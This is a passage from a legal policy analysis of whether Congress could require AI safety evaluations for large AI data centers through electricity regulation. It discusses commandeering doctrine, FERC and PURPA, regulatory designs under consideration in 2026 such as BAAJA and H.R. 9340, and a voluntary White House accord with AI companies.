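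Congress could therefore extend federal regulation to retail sales to large AI campuses, including those in ERCOT and those that buy from city-owned utilities. It could also change the standard FERC applies without changing FERC's jurisdiction. For example, it could declare a transmission tariff unjust and unreasonable if the tariff lets a utility serve a campus whose models no outside party has evaluated. *NAACP v. FPC* would not prevent this, because that decision limited the Commission's authority, not Congress's.

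### What PURPA asked of state commissions

Mississippi challenged the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, or PURPA. Congress passed it during the energy crisis of the 1970s, when many utilities still charged customers less per unit the more electricity they used. Congress wanted to discourage waste without setting retail rates itself.

PURPA gave state commissions a list of standards to consider, such as charging more at times of day when electricity costs more to supply. For each standard, a commission had to give public notice and hold a hearing. It could then adopt or reject the standard, but had to explain a rejection in writing. Another part of PURPA exempted certain small power plants from some state utility laws and required state commissions to carry out FERC's rules on utilities' purchases from those plants.

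Mississippi and its utility commission won in the trial court, but the Supreme Court reversed. It treated the exemption for small plants as ordinary preemption of state law. It also saw little problem with requiring state commissions to carry out the purchase rules, because they could do this by settling disputes between utilities and plant owners. Mississippi's commission already settled similar disputes, and state courts have long had to apply federal law.

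The duty to consider federal standards was harder to defend, because Congress was dictating part of a state agency's agenda. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that Congress could have preempted the field by taking over the regulation of private utilities completely. It had instead taken the milder course of letting states keep regulating as long as they considered its suggestions, and a state that objected could stop regulating utilities.

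Four justices dissented in part. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1982), Justice Lewis Powell objected to the procedures that PURPA imposed on state agencies, while Justice O'Connor, joined by two others, objected to the duty to consider as well. O'Connor thought states had no real choice to stop regulating, because none could abandon its electricity customers. She wrote that PURPA drafted state commissions into "the national bureaucratic army." She also disputed that PURPA was milder than preemption, arguing that state officials can spend their time on something else if Congress takes over a field, whereas PURPA made them work on Congress's priorities.

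If courts applied Blackmun's argument without limits, Congress could order states to do almost anything and call the order a concession, because it could instead preempt a great deal of state law. O'Connor had the chance to set a limit ten years later.

### The rule against commandeering

*New York v. United States* (1992), in which Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority, concerned a federal law on low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated gloves from hospitals. Few states wanted to host disposal sites, so Congress had told each state to arrange for the disposal of the waste produced within its borders. A state that failed to do so by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste if its producers asked, or else pay for the damage the producers suffered.

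The Court struck down this "take title" provision because it made states choose between regulating waste as Congress directed and taking responsibility for private companies' waste, and Congress could not have imposed either requirement alone. O'Connor also worried that if Congress orders a state to choose a dump site, angry residents will blame state officials, and the members of Congress who made the decision may escape the blame.

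*Printz v. United States* (1997) applied the rule to individual officials. Congress had required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national computer system was ready. The government argued that the task was temporary and involved little policymaking. The Court struck down the requirement and refused to weigh the burden against the importance of the goal.

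In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that barred most states, including New Jersey, from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey wanted to allow it. The Court saw no real difference between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one. It explained that a federal law can preempt state law only if it rests on one of Congress's constitutional powers and regulates private parties rather than states.

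These cases make the wording of a federal AI-safety law very important:

| What the federal law says | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Each state shall prohibit electric service to an unevaluated AI campus | Invalid under *New York* |
| State commission staff shall check each campus's evaluation before approving service | Invalid under *Printz*, even if the check takes five minutes |
| No state may authorize service to an unevaluated AI campus | Invalid under *Murphy* |
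| No company may operate, and no utility may power, an unevaluated AI campus | Valid preemption |

City-owned utilities complicate the last row because they are part of state government. Under *Murphy*, however, Congress can regulate an activity that both states and private companies engage in, if it treats them alike. A ban covering every utility would probably bind Santa Clara's city-owned utility as well as Dominion, a private company. A law aimed only at city-owned utilities would face more legal risk.

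None of these decisions overruled *FERC v. Mississippi*. Each time, the Court distinguished PURPA because it only required state commissions to consider the federal standards and let them reject those standards. That requirement remains valid, but Congress can no longer justify ordering a state to adopt a standard by arguing that it could have preempted the field. *Printz* also left open whether Congress can make state officials report information to a federal agency. Congress could avoid the question by collecting a list of large campuses from the utilities.

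### A federal certificate

The most direct version of the hypothetical rule would require a federal certificate before anyone could switch on the power to a large AI data center. Companies already need a certificate from FERC before they build an interstate gas pipeline. An agency with expertise in AI would be a better choice than FERC to issue the data center certificates, though it could rely on PJM or NERC to judge voltage ride-through.

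The agency would decide whether the campus had met all three parts of the rule. The state could still reject the site under its zoning laws or require collateral, unless Congress preempted those powers too. The state could also refuse to help enforce the federal rule. If a utility supplied the campus without a certificate, federal officials would have to take the utility and the developer to court themselves.

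Sen. Markey's draft bill, *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, would require a federal commission to examine individual data centers, though for other reasons. The commission would have to consult FERC, zoning boards, state utility commissions, consumer advocates and others about a data center.

A certificate would pose few commandeering problems if Congress placed the duty on companies rather than states. A developer would be more likely to object under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech. A developer could argue that having to wait for an official's approval restrains its speech in advance. The government would answer that it was regulating the operation of a dangerous machine, and that model weights are not written for people to read. The Supreme Court has not settled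 the question.

Congress would also have to decide whether to exempt campuses that already have power, as states often do. If it required those campuses to obtain a certificate by a deadline, their owners might claim compensation for lost investments, but allowing a reasonable time to comply would weaken that claim.

### A duty to consider a standard

Congress could instead add an AI-safety standard to PURPA. The law's list of standards has grown since 1978, and the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) would add the 22nd numbered standard. That bill deals with costs rather than AI safety, but it shows how such a standard would work.

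The committee version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), covers data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 MW at one site. Under its standard, a utility would charge the data center, through its rates, the full added cost of the power plants, lines and other upgrades needed to serve it, even if the data center left early. The utility would also have to obtain financial assurances or contributions before building those upgrades. An earlier version could have covered other customers above 100 MW, but the committee narrowed it to data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

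Each state commission would have one year to begin considering the standard or set a hearing date, and two years to decide. A utility that no commission regulates would have to consider the standard itself. The duty would not apply where the state had already adopted a comparable standard for the utility, held a proceeding on one, or voted on one in the legislature. Virginia's commission could therefore argue that its 2025 order on Dominion's largest customers was enough.

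The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 52 to 0, according to E&E News' *House committee approves data center energy bill*, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reports that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sought quick passage in the Senate the next day but failed. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked the bill because he thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs* (2026) quotes him as calling the bill's framework "basically a voluntary structure."

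Heinrich was right about the text, which would let a commission hold a hearing and then reject the standard. That weakness is also why the duty would probably survive a constitutional challenge. The SHIELD Act (H.R. 7066) takes the same approach at a lower threshold. According to EPRI, it would direct state regulators to consider a separate rate class for customers above 75 MW, and priority connections for some that bring their own zero-emission power.

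If Congress wrote parts (b) and (c) of the hypothetical rule as a PURPA standard, a state commission could also reject them on the ground that it lacked authority over AI, since PURPA does not expand a commission's powers under state law. The hearings might still be useful because they would put evidence about model security before officials who had never examined it. But a developer could avoid the standard by building in any state that rejected it.

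### Federal minimums with a federal fallback

Under conditional preemption, Congress sets minimum rules and lets each state choose whether to enforce them. If a state declines, a federal agency enforces the rules there. Congress used this design for surface coal mining in 1977. A state could submit a program that met the federal minimums, and the Interior Department would regulate the mines in states that did not. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) because no state had to take part.

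For AI data centers, the minimums could be the three parts of the hypothetical rule. Virginia might run its own program and set a stricter ride-through requirement. Georgia might decline, and a developer there would then apply to the federal agency. The developer would gain nothing on safety rules by choosing Georgia, so this design handles competition between states much better than a duty to consider would.

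The design depends on a federal agency that can carry out evaluations in every state that declines. If Congress did not pay for enough evaluators, campuses in those states would either wait indefinitely or start without an evaluation. When a state declines, Congress can replace its rules for private companies, but it could not make the state pay for damage caused by a model trained there, because that would look much like the take-title provision in *New York*.

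### Grants with conditions

Congress can also pay states to adopt rules it could not order them to adopt. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court required Congress to state such conditions clearly and suggested that they should relate to the purpose of the money. It also recognized that an offer could be so coercive that a state had no real choice.

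The Court found that kind of coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had threatened to withhold all Medicaid money from any state that refused to expand the program. Medicaid accounted for more than a fifth of the average state's budget, and federal money covered more than half the cost. The Court held that Congress could withhold the new money from those states, but not the money for the existing program.

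Suppose Congress offered each state $50 million a year for grid planning if its legislature required outside evaluations before large AI campuses received power. The amount is too small to coerce a state. Opponents could argue that evaluations have little to do with grid planning, so Congress would be safer offering the money for inspecting AI data centers. Persuading states to accept would be the greater problem, because a state that expected to collect $200 million a year in taxes from new campuses might prefer to keep its rules loose.

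The four designs differ most in who makes the final decision:

| Design | Who decides whether the campus meets the standard | What a state may refuse | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal certificate | A federal agency | To help enforce it | First Amendment claims; wording that orders states to act |
| Duty to consider | The state commission, if it adopts the standard | The standard itself, after considering it | A narrower reading of *FERC v. Mississippi*; limits in state law |
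| Federal minimums | The state, or a federal agency if the state declines | To run the program | First Amendment claims; a penalty that falls on the state itself |
| Conditional grant | The state, if it accepts the money | The money and its conditions | Coercion, unclear conditions or a weak link to the grant's purpose |

### A duty on developers that leaves electricity out

Congress could also regulate the AI developer instead of the data center's power supply. A statute could require any company that trains a sufficiently powerful model to pass a security audit and let outside evaluators test the model before release. A federal agency could enforce these requirements with daily fines and ask a court to block the release. As a stronger sanction, Congress could authorize orders to stop training or shut down a model.

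This is the simplest design, and it avoids most of the problems in electricity law. Like California's law, it would apply no matter who owned the developer's computers or supplied their power. It could cover a model trained overseas if the developer sold it in the United States. State commissions would have nothing to enforce, so the rule against commandeering would hardly matter. The First Amendment arguments would remain, because they concern the model rather than the power supply.

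Regulating data centers through their electricity supply still has two advantages. A 500 MW connection is hard to hide, and cutting off power stops a data center immediately, even if the developer ignores a court order. Congress could keep both advantages by requiring utilities to tell the AI agency about every very large computing site and by letting a court order a utility to disconnect a developer that had defied the agency. Neither measure would require putting the evaluation duty in a tariff or a retail contract.

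Parts (b) and (c) of the hypothetical rule would need a new law whether or not officials relied on electricity law, so there is little reason to make a utility the main enforcer. Officials may still want to use electricity law because it already exists, while Congress has not passed a general AI-safety statute.

### Congress redraws part of the line

Congress can readily change the rules for retail electricity when enough members agree, as it showed in late 2026 with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The bill mainly speeds up permits for power plants, transmission lines and other projects, but it also sets rules on what data centers must pay. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, according to KDLL's *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). The House followed on December 1, by 249 to 176, according to KBFT's *Roll Call* (2026).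 Sweeney's *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) reports that the bill was awaiting President Trump's signature on December 3. Trump had urged Congress to pass it.

Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Senate-passed bill, says the bill would ban utilities from shifting the added retail cost of serving a data center to other customers. FERC could not have issued that ban under the existing Act. Utilities would also have to obtain financial assurances or contributions before building what a new data center required. If the hypothetical campus needed $200 million of new equipment, its developer would have to cover that cost even if it abandoned the project.

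The September version applied this "ratepayer protection floor" to data centers of at least 20 MW, including several sites under common ownership, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). Because the floor was a minimum, a state could charge a data center more and use the difference to lower other customers' bills. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) treats the floor as a set of policies that states could adopt. Legal 500 reads it as binding on utilities, and Sheppard's account of the later version supports that reading. Under *Murphy*, a binding floor is still lawful if it regulates what utilities charge, even though a state commission normally approves the charge.

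BAAJA would also change what FERC must do about transmission rates. In the September version, Congress itself would declare these rates unjust and unreasonable if they charged data centers less than both their share of the existing grid and the cost of expanding it for them. FERC would have 270 days to revise its pricing policy, another 270 to propose a rule and a year to finish it. If the final bill kept that timetable and Trump signed it in December 2026, the rule might not be ready until mid-2029. Goggin and colleagues estimate that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the changes, $35 billion more than under current policy.

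Congress could write an AI-safety condition in the same way, by declaring what counts as a reasonable rate or term. BAAJA does not appear to do this. The two legal summaries describe data center provisions on costs, power supply and reporting, but none on model weights or evaluations. Sheppard notes that the bill recognizes states' authority to make service conditional on new generation or on limits to the power a customer draws from the grid. A developer might argue that Congress, by naming these conditions, meant to exclude others, such as a model evaluation. A state could answer that the bill preserves its authority over retail service, as Legal 500 says the September version did.

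Other bills would settle the jurisdictional question that FERC left open in June 2026. A proposal by Heinrich, published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, would add a section on large-load interconnection to the Federal Power Act. It would cover new or expanded loads of at least 150 MW behind one connection, including the hypothetical campus. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* calls the proposal a major change for FERC and notes that Heinrich agrees with Energy Secretary Wright on federal authority.

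Senator Adam Schiff's S. 4559 would also require FERC to issue a rule on connecting large loads. Its findings cite national security, technological leadership, reliability and household electricity bills. In the House, the *Power for the People Act of 2026* would promote separate waiting lists and rate classes for data centers. In its *Section by Section Summary of the Power for the People Act* (2026), Paul Tonko's office argues that grid operators already have authority to act against rising bills and blackouts.

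If Congress gave FERC jurisdiction over data centers' connections to the grid, the ride-through requirement would be easier to justify. Model evaluations and audits of model weights would still be hard to justify unless Congress also expanded the meaning of "just and reasonable."

Food & Water Watch's *The “Ratepayer Protection” Act Won’t Protect Us from Data Centers* calls for a federal moratorium on data center construction while lawmakers study the effects. Congress could use its commerce power to impose one on private developers, but under *Murphy* it could not simply forbid states to issue permits. A moratorium would slow the growth of computing power but would not require anyone to test the models that existing data centers run.

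Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers* reports that they are expected to introduce a range of bills on AI and data centers. Trump could still veto them.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has also sought promises from companies without new legislation. One pledge asks data center developers and technology companies to build or buy their own power supply. CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* reports that, according to the White House, major AI companies, hundreds of utilities and dozens of data center operators have signed it.

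On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement on AI itself, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

The accord comes closer to parts (b) and (c) of the hypothetical rule than any of the electricity bills. It did not need FERC, a state commission or a vote in Congress, and it applies to the companies wherever they train their models and whoever sells them power. But outside auditors can check a company's controls without testing its models for dangerous capabilities. The accord is also voluntary, so a developer that has not signed would not have to hire an auditor. And it is legally unenforceable, so it would not let the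 government fine a company or stop its training if an auditor found that the company guarded its model weights badly.
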